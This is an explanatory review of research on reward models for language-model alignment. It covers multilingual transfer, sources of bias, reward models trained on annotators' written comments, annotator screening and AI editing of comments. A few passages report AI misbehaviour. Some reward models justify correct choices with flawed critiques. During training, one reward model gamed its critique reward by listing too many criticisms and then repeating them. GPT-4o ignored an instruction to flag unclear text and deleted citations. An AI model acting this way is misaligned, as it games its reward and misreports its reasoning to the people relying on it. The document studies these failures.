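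Average accuracy fell by about 3% for language models that act as judges. It fell by more than 8% for conventional reward models, which output a score directly, and for models trained by direct preference optimisation. The drop was larger on conversation than on reasoning. For example, one reward model built on Llama lost 20.8 points on ordinary chat and 6.6 on reasoning. Models did better in languages with more training data, and their average accuracy ranged from 62.8% in Arabic to 68.7% in Portuguese.

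Some of the loss comes from the translations, since switching from a weaker system to Google Translate raised scores by 1 to 3%. The correct answers came from the original English test. After the team refined the data, native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish agreed with these answers 94 to 98% of the time on a sample, so most still held after translation. But a test built this way measures whether a reward model keeps its English judgements in another language, and isn't designed to detect whether Hindi speakers like a different kind of answer.

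In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) found that reward models trained in English beat those trained in the target language by 3 to 4% on average. They machine-translated 86,000 English comparisons into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, trained a reward model on each language version, and tested the models on translations of RewardBench. The table gives the English-trained models' advantage in percentage points, first for reward models built on Llama and then for those built on Qwen.

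| Test language | Overall | Chat | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | +4.3 / +2.6 | +7.2 / +2.0 | +6.9 / +5.4 |
| Italian | +6.0 / +3.2 | +7.6 / +6.1 | +9.4 / +3.2 |
| Korean | +4.3 / +4.3 | +0.2 / +2.3 | +12.9 / +12.2 |
| Chinese | +4.6 / +2.8 | −14.0 / −11.1 | +26.7 / +16.9 |

Training reward models in English helped most with reasoning in Korean and Chinese. For ordinary chat in Chinese, where tone and phrasing matter more, the reward models trained in Chinese scored 11 to 14 points higher, a difference the overall averages don't show.

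Hong and colleagues attribute the advantage of English to how reward-model training changes the underlying model. Llama and Qwen already represent many languages before this training. Training on English comparisons changed these representations least, while training on other languages, especially Korean, made the representations of different languages more alike. Translation errors are another likely cause. The reasoning test includes a lot of programming, and if the translator garbled code or mathematics in the training data, the target-language models learned from damaged examples.

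The advantage carried over, at least in part, to language models. When Hong and colleagues used the reward models to choose training examples for a larger Qwen model, the English-trained reward models gave results equal to, or at most 1.5 points worse than, those from the target-language ones. Another language model judged the results, so it is unclear whether native speakers would agree.

These results are evidence against the assumption that data in the target language is always better. They do not show that native-speaking annotators are unnecessary, because none took part. Both sets of reward models learned from the same preference comparisons, one from the original text and the other from a machine translation. Native speakers judging responses written in their own language could add information about tone and idiom that neither version contained.

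### Where a bias comes from

An audit can show that a reward model favours some kind of text without showing why. The annotators may have preferred that kind of text, it may have tended to be better in the responses they compared, or the reward model may have acquired the preference in pretraining.

The responses being compared can create a length bias that no annotator has. Suppose, for example, that every comparison pairs a strong model's answer with a weak model's. The strong model's answer is longer in 80% of pairs, and annotators choose it 75% of the time, whatever its length. The longer answer then wins in 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 65% of pairs. A reward model that can't fully judge quality will learn to reward length, although the annotators were indifferent to it. In HelpSteer3, where every pool's preferred responses were longer on average, the same process could account for some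 of the difference.

Reward models can also learn the style of whichever models wrote the responses. Fein and colleagues measured how much more probable each of 4,800 responses was under one language model than under nine others, and compared this with its reward. The correlations were weak on average (about 0.1) but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models, so responses that resembled certain models' writing tended to earn higher or lower rewards. If annotators mostly chose between texts from one family of models, the reward model could learn that family's habits whether or not the annotators liked them.

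In the mathematics results, differences in data and training seem to have affected verbosity bias more than the choice of base model did, although five reward models are too few to be sure. The Allen Institute and Skywork both built a reward model on Llama 3.1 8B, but verbosity lowered the Allen Institute model's score by 25.0 points and the Skywork model's by only 7.5. The three Skywork models were trained the same way on different base models, and their scores fell by more similar amounts, from 7.5 to 13.9 points.

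The base model can greatly affect which moral values a reward model scores highly. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested ten reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They scored every word or word fragment in each model's vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work, they had studied two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same comparisons. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the Llama-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom".

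The pattern extended beyond these two words. Llama-based reward models ranked words about individual achievement higher than Gemma-based ones did, and words about relationships lower. The language models differed in the same way before they were turned into reward models.

Christian and colleagues measured the contrast by reversing the formula for the ideal policy. If training with a reward r turns one model into another, then up to a constant, r equals β times the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. The difference between any two language models can therefore stand in for a reward. Rare words can distort this ratio, so the researchers weighted it by how often the models would use the word:

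score = ½ (p + q) × ln(q / p)

Here p is the word's probability under Gemma and q is its probability under Llama. A hypothetical word with probabilities of 20% and 60% would score 0.4 × ln 3, or about 0.44. For the "greatest thing" question, "Freedom" scored 0.50, the highest of more than 85,000 entries, and "Love" scored −0.39, the lowest apart from a formatting symbol.

To see whether preference labels would override these differences, the researchers trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons from Skywork, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. With another dataset, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to largely remove the difference between Llama and Gemma, and a gap between Qwen and the other two still remained. HelpSteer3-Preference is much smaller, with about 40,000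 pairs.

This is strong evidence that pretraining can give a reward model values that did not come from its annotators, because the annotators' choices were the same for both base models. But most of the evidence comes from one-word answers to unusual questions. A slight preference for "Freedom" over "Love" may have little effect when a reward model compares two long answers about tax forms or a quarrel between friends.

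Because of these other possible causes, auditors can attribute a difference between reward models to the annotators only if everything else stays the same. Two groups of annotators would have to judge the same responses, and the reward models trained on their labels would have to start from the same base model. None of the audits described here compared reward models trained on labels from more and less proficient annotators.

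## Reward models trained on annotators' written comments

A conventional reward model outputs only a number, so auditors have to infer what it favours. A generative reward model writes a critique before it chooses, so anyone can read its stated reasons. Developers have mostly trained generative reward models by reinforcement learning on preference labels alone. The model writes several critiques of the same pair of responses, and training makes the ones that end in the right choice more likely. A critique that reaches the right choice gets the same reward whether its reasons are good or bad.

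Because there are only two possible answers, bad reasons often go unnoticed. Suppose a model finds the real difference between the responses in 60% of pairs and guesses in the rest. It will choose correctly in 80% of pairs, but a quarter of those correct choices will be guesses with made-up justifications.

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared models' critiques with the comments that HelpSteer3's annotators had written about the same responses. They reported that 20 to 30% of correct choices came with a flawed critique, but some of the models they tested had higher rates. The rate was 26% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 44% for a small open reward model. On mathematics problems, by contrast, models very rarely reached the right answer through invalid reasoning.

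A critique counts as "flawed" here if its main points don't sufficiently match the human comment. Some of these critiques are wrong. In one of the researchers' examples, a model picks the better of two answers about the French Revolution, but it does so because of the answer's structure and calls both answers accurate, although the annotator had found historical errors in the other one. But a critique would also count as flawed if it made a valid point that the annotator hadn't written down, so the measured rate of flawed critiques depends partly on how complete the annotators' comments are.

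Several recent methods reward a model for agreeing with human comments as well as for choosing correctly. Under these methods, what annotators mention or omit can affect what the reward model learns, even if their preference labels stay the same.

### Comments as instructions for revision

An earlier method used comments to improve a model's answers directly. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, hired experienced annotators to comment on machine-written summaries of 5,000 Reddit posts. Each comment had to address the summary's most important shortcoming, but annotators could phrase it however they liked. An instruction-following version of GPT-3 then wrote five revisions of each summary based on the comment and picked the one that seemed to follow it best. The researchers trained the basic GPT-3 model to imitate the chosen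 revisions.

The model is trained to imitate the revision and isn't given the comment, so an annotator's grammatical errors would do little harm as long as the revising model interpreted the comment correctly. Human evaluators preferred the output of the model trained on revisions to a human-written summary 31.3% of the time, compared with 28.9% for a model trained directly on summaries the annotators wrote themselves. The gap is about as large as its standard error, so the two methods seem to have done about equally well.

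Models seemed to learn somewhat different things from comments and preference labels. When the researchers also trained a reward model on comparisons and used it to pick the best of 64 summaries from the revision-trained model, evaluators preferred the result to a human summary 50.8% of the time, a higher rate than with either kind of feedback alone.

The comments explain only part of the improvement in the summaries. Evaluators preferred a revision to the original 59.4% of the time when the model was only told to improve the summary, and 63.9% when it also had the comment. Choosing the best of five revisions raised this to 69.1%, but the chosen revision fixed the problem named in the comment only 57.4% of the time.

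The way people write comments may also matter. In an earlier version of the work, the researchers wrote the comments themselves, often describing what a good summary should include. Training on 100 of those comments was enough to beat the instruction-following model that had written the original summaries, but training on 100 comments from the hired annotators was not. Scheurer and colleagues suspect that the greater variety in the annotators' comments was a significant cause. As further evidence, a method that picked revisions by their similarity to the comment had worked on the researchers' comments but did no better than chance on the annotators'. However, other parts of the method had also changed, and the two sets of comments differed in the kind of advice they gave rather than the quality of their English.

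### How RM-NLHF scores a critique

Wang, Wang and colleagues call their method RM-NLHF. It starts with a comparison from HelpSteer3, including the preference label and the human comment. The reward model writes eight critiques of the two responses, each ending in a choice between them. A second language model, GPT-5 mini, then reads each critique alongside the human comment and lists the *core arguments* in both, meaning those strong enough to justify the choice by themselves.

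GPT-5 mini next counts how many core arguments match. To match, two arguments must make the same point about the same response, so praising one response for its detail doesn't match praise of the other. Let h be the number of core arguments in the human comment, g the number in the model's critique and t the number that match. Precision is t/g, the share of the model's arguments that the human also made. Recall is t/h, the share of the human's arguments that the model found. The F1 score combines the two:

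F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2t / (g + h)

If F1 is above 0.5, the critique earns a bonus, λ, which the developer sets between 0 and 1. The full reward is:

- −1 if the output has the wrong format
- 0 if the choice is wrong
- 1 if the choice is right but F1 is 0.5 or less
- 1 + λ if the choice is right and F1 is above 0.5

A good critique receives no reward if it leads to the wrong choice. Without this restriction, the model's agreement with human comments stopped improving later in training.

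The human comment makes the second model's task much easier. The researchers tested this by labelling 49 critiques as correct or incorrect by hand. GPT-5 mini's verdicts matched 24 of their labels when it judged the critiques directly, and 42 when it compared core arguments with the human comment. The second result is 86% agreement, which means about one critique in seven would get the wrong score, although with so few examples the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 73% to 93%.

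The researchers first rewarded recall alone, but the reward model learned to write too many criticisms, since each one was another chance to match the human. They switched to F1, which discourages this because every extra criticism lowers precision. With longer training, the model began repeating the same criticism, so the researchers told GPT-5 mini to give a score of zero to any critique that repeated one.

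GPT-5 mini compares meanings, so the reward model gains nothing by copying an annotator's phrasing or mistakes. Its critiques still used a wider vocabulary, with 4,436 different adjectives and verbs compared with 1,633 for a model trained on choices alone. It used "incorrect" and "unusable" more often, and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often. The model has to find the same fault the annotator found, so it can't rely on general praise.

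### Pairs without comments

Most preference datasets have no written comments. RM-NLHF therefore trains another model, the *MetaRM*, to predict the reward a critique would have received if a human comment were available. The MetaRM takes the prompt, the two responses and the critique, and outputs a number between 0 and 1 + λ. It is trained on HelpSteer3, where GPT-5 mini can calculate the actual reward, and then supplies the bonus for pairs from other datasets. The preference label still determines whether the choice was right.

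The reward model's critiques change as it learns, so a MetaRM trained only at the start becomes less accurate. The researchers therefore keep updating it on new critiques of HelpSteer3 pairs. In one test, they hid the comments for half of HelpSteer3 and used an updated MetaRM for that half. The reward model did about as well as one trained with all the comments. Giving the bonus only to the half with comments worked worse than ignoring the comments.

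The MetaRM greatly extends the influence of HelpSteer3's annotators. Only 36,000 of the about 164,000 pairs in the main training set came with comments. For the other 128,000, the bonus depended on a prediction of whether HelpSteer3's annotators would have made similar points. If they tended to overlook a certain kind of fault, the MetaRM could learn to undervalue critiques that mention it, including critiques of responses that none of them had read. Wang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the comments may not transfer well to populations with different regional or cultural preferences.

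The main results show a modest gain in accuracy. The smaller of two models trained with RM-NLHF averaged 63.4% accuracy across seven benchmarks, compared with 61.6% without the bonus. (The paper gives the first average as 64.8%, but its seven scores average 63.4%.) The researchers conclude that the MetaRM works better when it learns from HelpSteer3 alone than when it also learns from the pairs without comments, but with the corrected average the difference is only 0.1 points.

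The researchers also trained two copies of a small language model for 100 steps, one with the RM-NLHF reward model and one with a reward model trained on choices alone. Four other language models compared the answers and preferred the first copy's 52% of the time and the second's 39%, with ties for the rest. The first copy's answers were also shorter. This is good evidence that training a reward model on written comments can change how a language model writes. But the experiment used only one set of comments, so it can't show whether comments from different annotators would have had a different effect.

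### EnGRICH

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *EnGRICH* that a single bonus discards most of the information in a comment. An annotator may have noticed three faults, but the reward model learns only whether its critique matched the comment well enough. EnGRICH turns comments into *rubrics*, short checklists of the points a good critique of a particular pair should make.

The method uses 12,000 HelpSteer3 pairs with comments and 48,000 pairs from other datasets without them. A large language model converts the human comments into reference rubrics. A smaller model, the rubric generator, learns to produce similar rubrics of one to five points from the prompt and responses alone. A third model, the verifier, checks each of the reward model's critiques against the rubric. It labels a point as a *match* if the critique makes it correctly, *missing* if the critique omits it or covers it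 only partly, and *incorrect* if the critique contradicts it.

With m matches, u missing points and e incorrect ones, the score is:

Keypoint-F1 = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

An incorrect point lowers the score more than a missing one. A critique that makes two of four points and omits the others scores 4/6, or 0.67. If it gets the other two wrong instead, it scores 4/8, or 0.5. As in RM-NLHF, a wrong choice receives a reward of 0 and a right one receives 1 plus a bonus. Here, the bonus is proportional to the score (half of it, in the experiments) instead of depending on a threshold.

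EnGRICH also uses the rubric when all eight of the reward model's attempts at a pair end in the wrong choice. None of them earns a reward, so the model has no better attempt to learn from. EnGRICH then shows the model one of its critiques with the rubric and the verifier's labels, and asks for a revision without telling it which response people preferred. If the revision ends in the right choice, it replaces the failed attempt in training.

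The rubric generator also continues to learn. On pairs with comments, it gets a higher reward for rubrics that rank critiques in the same order as the reference rubric does. On the other pairs, it gets a higher reward for rubrics that score critiques with the right choice above those with the wrong one.

The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks for reward models built on two base models. The averages for the two partial versions of EnGRICH are calculated from their benchmark scores.

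| Training | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH, rubric generator fixed after learning from comments | 66.2% | 66.7% |
| EnGRICH, no bonus for critiques | 66.9% | 68.2% |
| EnGRICH, complete | 69.2% | 70.3% |

EnGRICH scored about three points higher than training on choices alone, with both base models. RM-NLHF made almost no difference in this test. That casts some doubt on its earlier results, although researchers may tune a rival's method less carefully than their own.

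It is harder to tell how much of EnGRICH's gain came from human comments. When the rubric generator learned from the comments and then stayed fixed, the reward models did about as well as those trained on choices alone. Most of the gain appeared only when the generator kept learning, and much of that learning used pairs without comments. But the comments did contribute something that the labels did not. Li and colleagues kept all 60,000 preference labels while varying the number of pairs with comments from none to 12,000, and both accuracy and critique quality improved as comments were added.

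The critique bonus improved the critiques more than the choices. With Gemma 3, it cut the share of correct choices that came with a flawed critique from 26% to 17%. Li and colleagues also used each reward model to train a small language model. On a creative writing test, the model trained with EnGRICH scored 21.4, compared with 19.2 for choices alone and 19.7 for RM-NLHF. On a test of following precise instructions, EnGRICH scored 87.1, choices alone 83.7 and RM-NLHF 84.1.

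### What a short comment could do

These formulas suggest that the number of points an annotator writes down could affect what the reward model learns. Neither paper reports this effect, so the following example is an inference from the formulas.

Suppose two responses are drafts of an email declining an invitation, and everyone prefers the first. The reward model's critique lists three advantages of the first draft: it is warmer, gives a reason for declining, and is easier to read. One annotator writes only that the first draft is warmer. Another writes that it is warmer, gives a reason, and suggests another date.

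Both annotators chose the same draft, and RM-NLHF scores the same critique against each annotator's comment. The critique shares one point with the short comment, so F1 = 2 × 1 / (3 + 1) = 0.5, which is not above the threshold and earns no bonus. It shares two points with the longer comment, so F1 = 2 × 2 / (3 + 3) ≈ 0.67, which earns the bonus.

| Points in human comment | Points in critique | Matches | F1 | Bonus |
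|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | Yes |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | Yes |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 | No |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | No |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | Yes |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 0.75 | Yes |

Besides making the bonus harder to earn, short comments change which critiques earn it. This matters because training compares the eight critiques of the same pair with one another. With a one-point comment, only critiques with one or two core arguments can earn the bonus. With a three-point comment, a critique has to include at least two of the annotator's points. A reward model trained on one-point comments would therefore tend to write narrow critiques, while one trained on fuller comments would tend to write critiques that cover several faults.

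Keypoint-F1 works differently because it counts only the points in the rubric. With a four-point rubric, a critique that makes two of the points scores 0.67. With a one-point rubric, a critique that makes that point scores 1, however many other points it adds. A thorough critique therefore isn't marked down under a short rubric, but it also scores no higher than a critique that makes only the rubric's point.

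Both methods have features that would weaken the effect. In RM-NLHF, if a human comment identifies a fatal error, such as a critical factual mistake, GPT-5 mini counts that error as the comment's only core argument. A long comment that also lists four lesser faults then counts the same as a short one that mentions only the error. Comment length should therefore matter mostly for pairs without a fatal error, where the choice depends on tone, organisation or completeness. In EnGRICH, the rubric generator writes the rubric for each pair without seeing that pair's comment, so one brief comment would hardly matter. But if most comments were brief, the generator might learn to write short rubrics for every pair.

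A short comment can also make several points. "Warmer, gives a reason, offers another date" makes three in seven words, while some people take fifty words to make one. In HelpSteer3, the Multilingual pool wrote the shortest comments and probably had the most second-language writers, but word counts alone aren't enough to tell whether its annotators made fewer points.

Researchers could test the inference without recruiting anyone. They could delete all but the most important point from each HelpSteer3 comment, train one reward model on the shortened comments and another on the originals, and count the valid faults that each finds in new responses. If both found about as many, brief comments would be much less of a concern.

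### Merging and standardising comments

Developers can use a language model to rewrite comments in a standard form before training. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, did this with HelpSteer3. They gave a language model the conversation, the two responses and the annotators' comments, and had it produce a single list of separate points. It merged duplicates and left out conflicting statements and vague or purely subjective remarks. It could make a vague remark more specific using details from elsewhere in the feedback, but was not allowed to add its own criticisms. The researchers checked 93 of the lists by hand and found them faithful to the comments.

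In one example, a user asks about the plot of the television series *Continuum*. Three annotators each wrote several sentences of comments, which the language model reduced to four points. Two are about invented plot details, one is about irrelevant information, and one is that a response is too wordy and confusing. The model discarded remarks such as "The response is perfectly helpful."

Standardising removes most traces of how an annotator writes, including awkward grammar, ornate phrasing and HelpSteer3's compulsory opening phrases. An annotator who takes eighty words to describe a fault has no more influence than one who takes ten. But standardising doesn't remove the annotator's taste. The complaint about wordiness in the *Continuum* example became a point on the list like any other, so an annotator who dislikes long answers can still pass that taste on to the reward model.

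Standardising also can't recover faults that annotators left out of their comments. If an annotator noticed a fault but didn't mention it, perhaps because it was hard to describe in English, the finished list is the same as if there were no fault. The rule against vague remarks could make this worse for less proficient writers. An annotator who calls a Japanese sentence "unnatural" may have noticed a real problem, but the language model will discard the remark unless the feedback has enough detail to make it specific.

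Merging several annotators' comments on the same pair helps when their omissions are independent. As a hypothetical example, if each annotator in one pool mentions a certain fault 70% of the time and each annotator in another pool mentions it 50% of the time, then with three annotators per pair, at least one will mention it 97% of the time in the first pool and 88% in the second. The gap between the pools shrinks from 20 percentage points to about 10. Merging won't help if everyone in a pool finds the same fault hard to put into words.

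The finished lists had similar numbers of points across HelpSteer3's pools. In a benchmark of 1,000 pairs, 250 from each pool, the lists averaged 4.1 points for Multilingual pairs, 4.3 for General, 4.5 for STEM and 4.6 for Code. Multilingual annotators' feedback was 23% shorter than General annotators', but their lists had only about 5% fewer points, which suggests that much of the extra length in the other pools' comments was not extra criticism. However, Wang, Liu and colleagues kept only pairs whose lists had three to seven points, because they considered very short and very long lists a sign of poor feedback. If Multilingual comments more often produced lists of one or two points, this filter would have hidden that difference.

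The researchers first used the lists to test 19 language models released over the previous year by their own company and others. Each model gave its five main reasons for preferring a response, and another model measured how many of the human points those reasons covered. The best models covered only about 40%. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the right response about equally often, but o3-mini's coverage was almost 50% lower. In one case, a user had asked for short advertisements under a strict length limit. The annotators and both models preferred the same response, but the annotators and o3 checked its length, while o3-mini praised it for using emoji and mentioning the limit.

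The lists also served to train reward models. The reward is 0 if the choice is wrong. Otherwise, it is the critique's *average precision*, which is higher when the points that match human points come earlier. This score is calculated by finding, for each matching point, the share of points up to and including it that match, then dividing the sum of these shares by the number of human points. If the first and third points in a critique match two of four human points, the score is (1/1 + 2/3) / 4, or 0.42.

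If an annotator's comment made only one point, this formula would give a critique a score of 1 when the matching point came first and 0.33 when it came third. Anything after the match would not lower the score. Short comments would thus train the reward model to start with whatever annotators usually mention, without discouraging it from adding more.

Training on the lists made the reward models more accurate than training on choices alone. On JudgeBench, a test of difficult questions about knowledge and reasoning, accuracy rose from 75.7% to 82.0% for the larger model and from 70.0% to 79.1% for the smaller one. A language model trained with the larger reward model scored 69.1% for creative writing when the reward model had learned from the lists, compared with 62.0% when it had learned from choices alone.

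The experiment also shows what a generative reward model may do without written comments to guide it. After training on choices alone, 62% of its reasons praised one response without comparing it to the other, up from 18% before training. Reasons that mentioned only format, length or tone also became more common. Training on the lists almost eliminated the one-sided praise and returned the reasons about style to near their original level. The drop in praise was partly due to the instructions for making the lists, which were to keep only faults, so praise could seldom match anything in them. An annotator who explains a choice mainly by what the better response did well would have little influence on such a reward model.

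### Vague comments and untested annotators

The methods above score a critique as a whole. *Text2Grad* (2026) instead ties phrases in the feedback to the spans of text they describe. In the ice example, the comment "'colder than the water' confuses temperature with density" identifies the faulty words, so training could discourage only those words. The comment "The explanation is wrong" doesn't identify them. Such methods probably depend less on an annotator's grammar than on whether the annotator can say exactly where a fault is. A second-language writer can do that by quoting a few words from the response.

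None of these papers tests whether annotators' proficiency affects the reward model. Wang, Liu and colleagues came closest when they had a different group of annotators comment on 207 pairs of creative writing. Language models that agreed most with HelpSteer3's annotators also tended to agree most with the new group (a rank correlation of 0.85), although the tasks differed. But the rankings can be similar even when the groups notice very different things, and the researchers didn't train a reward model on each group's comments.

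A direct test would hold the preference labels fixed. Researchers could take pairs on which more and less proficient annotators chose the same response, then train a separate reward model on each group's comments. If the base model and settings were also the same, any reliable difference between the models would have to come from the comments. Repeating the training with standardised comments would show how much of the difference was only style.

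## Screening annotators, correcting their text and detecting AI-written comments

A developer concerned about annotators' English can screen annotators, correct their text, or try to detect comments written by AI. Researchers have seldom measured how any of these measures affects the labels, and almost never how it affects a reward model.

### Removing inconsistent annotators

Some screening removes annotators whose judgements look unstable, without considering language. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that this filtering reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The data came from *PluriHarms* (2026), in which 100 people in the United States rated the harmfulness of English prompts from 0 to 100.

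The researchers grouped the prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy. For each annotator and theme they calculated:

inconsistency = (variance of the person's ratings within the theme) / (average variance of equally large random sets of that person's ratings)

They split the annotators at the median, repeatedly drew five per prompt, and took a majority vote with 50 as the threshold for "harmful". The verdict differed from that of the whole pool on 17 prompts when only the more consistent half voted, and on 11 when only the less consistent half did. Those 28 changes would be 18.6% of about 150 prompts, so the headline figure probably combines both comparisons. If so, removing the less consistent half changed only about 11% of the verdicts. Using a random half of the annotators would also change some close verdicts, so consistency may not explain all of that 11%.

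The more consistent half also gave harm ratings that were 13.19 points higher on average than the other half's. Dropping one half would therefore shift the pool's mean by only about half that amount, not by the 13 points that Ghafouri and colleagues attribute to filtering.

The measure is also weak because it compares ratings of different prompts. A careful reader might rate a question about preventing self-harm at 5 and a request for methods of self-harm at 95. Because both prompts belong to the same theme, the formula would count this sensible distinction as inconsistency.

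The study provides no evidence about language skill because proficiency was not among the traits it tested. Those traits, which included age, education, income, politics and several psychological measures, predicted almost none of the inconsistency in PluriHarms. In PRISM, which the researchers also analysed, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions, which poor English is unlikely to explain. In PluriHarms, someone gave 100 to one request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to another that used different technical terms. That person might not have understood the second request. PRISM includes self-reported proficiency, so researchers could check whether less proficient participants contradict themselves more often.

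Even a perfect consistency test would pass an annotator who always prefers ornate prose. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that people can apply an unusual reading of "helpful" very consistently, and they leave open whether filtering improves the reward model.

### Native speakers or a language test

Many projects recruit only native speakers. The best reason to do so is that a grammatical sentence can still sound wrong to people who grew up with the language. Native speakers seem to agree on what sounds natural. In *IndoPref* (2025), a dataset of Indonesian preference labels, two groups of native speakers reached an alpha of 0.862 on fluency. But the project had no second-language group, so it can't show that proficient learners would have judged differently.

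Requiring native speakers excludes many capable people. Riedler and colleagues instead recorded when their annotators had learned English and how well they read and wrote it. The annotators, mostly second-language speakers, had started learning at about age 8 on average. They rated their reading at 5.71 out of 6 and their writing at 5.24, a difference that a question about first language would miss. Yoo and colleagues found that learners' vocabulary and grammar tended to improve as they annotated, so a permanent label such as "non-native" is also a poor guide to their proficiency.

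In practice, developers often make exceptions to the rule. The volunteers for *CulturALL* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, had to be native speakers or "near-native", with more than five years of residence and study in the language community. The annotator for Japanese had ten years of study but only one year of residence. Years abroad don't establish proficiency, though that person's Japanese may well be excellent. For the Community Alignment dataset, the developers confirmed that annotators in four countries were native speakers. In India, they assigned each annotator to Hindi or English, whichever the annotator knew better, according to *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*.

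Nationality and workplace are worse substitutes. *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection* (Du and Koga, 2025) objects to research that treats authors at American institutions as native speakers, because many grew up or trained elsewhere.

A test measures ability directly, and developers can match it to the job by testing only reading for people who choose between answers, and both reading and writing for people who comment. For judging naturalness, a test could ask which of two grammatical sentences a native speaker would be more likely to use. Llama 2's grammar, reading and writing tests came close to this approach. MENLO's vendor required every contributor to pass a fluency certification, wherever they lived, and Whitehouse and colleagues also gave their expert annotators a 30-minute language interview.

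No published study seems to compare labels from applicants who passed such a test with labels from those who failed it. The case for testing therefore rests on the fact that it measures the skill directly, not on evidence that it improves reward models.

### Comments in the annotator's first language

Annotators who can easily read the text they are judging but struggle to write in English could comment in their first language, and the developer could translate the comments later. Annotators might then mention faults that they would otherwise leave out because the faults are hard to describe in English. No published study appears to have tried this and compared the results.

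Current practice is mostly the reverse. Like HelpSteer3, Community Alignment required comments in English, including from annotators in Brazil, France, India and Italy. *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* explains that the vendor's managers needed to audit the comments from every region. The vendor also screened annotators for some knowledge of English, so the developers warn that the preferences may not represent places where people speak no English.

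Auditing is a weaker reason now that language models can translate comments for the managers. The same project already paid professional translators to translate 1,146 English prompts into its other languages. But translation can change a comment's tone or make a vague remark definite, so a trial would need to keep the originals and have bilingual annotators check a sample of the translations.

### How AI editing changes what people wrote

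Asking a model to correct the annotator's English is cheaper than hiring someone else or paying a translator. Models are good at removing grammatical errors, but they may change other things too.

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, gave three models 86 student essays about self-driving cars, along with an expert's feedback on each, and had the models revise them. The essays were written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31 to 56% and increased adjectives by 40 to 87%. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". A model asked to correct only the grammar removed "perhaps", which made the claim more certain, and added a condition that was not in the original sentence, that the country would not be ready "until we can implement them efficiently".

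That study wasn't about second-language writers, and an experiment in the same paper recruited only native speakers. *The Cost of Perfect English* (Liu and Zhu, 2026) used four models to polish each of 106 essays by Chinese university students with upper-intermediate English. The table gives the average number of each feature per 1,000 words.

| Feature | Students | DeepSeek V3.2 | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 | Qwen 2.5 Max |
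|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words addressing or including the reader ("we", "you") | 17.2 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Hedges ("may", "perhaps") | 8.0 | 8.7 | 7.9 | 4.0 | 6.5 |
| Words expressing certainty ("must", "undoubtedly") | 9.3 | 8.6 | 7.2 | 4.9 | 7.4 |
| Rhetorical questions | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

All four models removed most of the words that engage the reader. Gemini halved the amount of hedging, while DeepSeek slightly increased it. Part of the change comes from the instructions, which asked for essays that met the standards of "elite American/British academic discourse". Asking the models to fix only the errors would probably have changed less, although the result from Abdulhai and colleagues suggests it would still have changed something.

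Politeness may be especially likely to be lost when a model edits text. In *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026) had five small open models make Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English more professional. The models dropped 71.5% of politeness markers such as "kindly" and 37.1% of regional vocabulary. An instruction to preserve regional expressions reduced the loss of such features by 29%. This evidence is weaker because the researchers counted words from a list and didn't ask speakers of these varieties whether the meaning had changed.

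Unclear comments are harder to correct than ungrammatical ones. August, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT enhance equity for global health publications?*, compared GPT-4o with a professional copyeditor on eight paragraphs and two tables from papers by Ugandan researchers. The copyeditor flagged seven unclear passages for the papers' writers to explain. GPT-4o flagged none, although it was instructed to, and rewrote unclear text according to its own interpretation. The researchers judged that 51 of its 83 readability changes improved the text and 12 made it worse. It also deleted ten pieces of key information, including citations.

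A model that corrects an annotator's comment may give an ambiguous remark a plausible but wrong meaning. For example, "second answer is too much" could mean that the answer is too long, too blunt or too enthusiastic. If the model changes this to "the second answer is excessively long", it produces a fluent complaint about verbosity that the annotator may not have intended. A generative reward model could then learn to make the same complaint. Developers who standardise comments with a model take a similar risk, but they can reduce it by discarding ambiguous remarks or asking the annotator to approve the edited version.

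### How often crowdworkers use AI

Annotators can also have a model write their comments. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West estimated in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that 33 to 46% of workers on MTurk had used a language model to summarise abstracts. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated a rate of around 30% for another summarisation task. Asking people not to use models and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, roughly halved the rate.

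More recent estimates of AI use vary widely by platform and task. In summer 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey about drones on two platforms. They identified likely AI users mainly by whether people copied the questions and pasted in outside text. They flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific, a platform popular with academic researchers, and 83.7% of 49 on MTurk. Many of the MTurk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together, and the figure may not represent MTurk as a whole.

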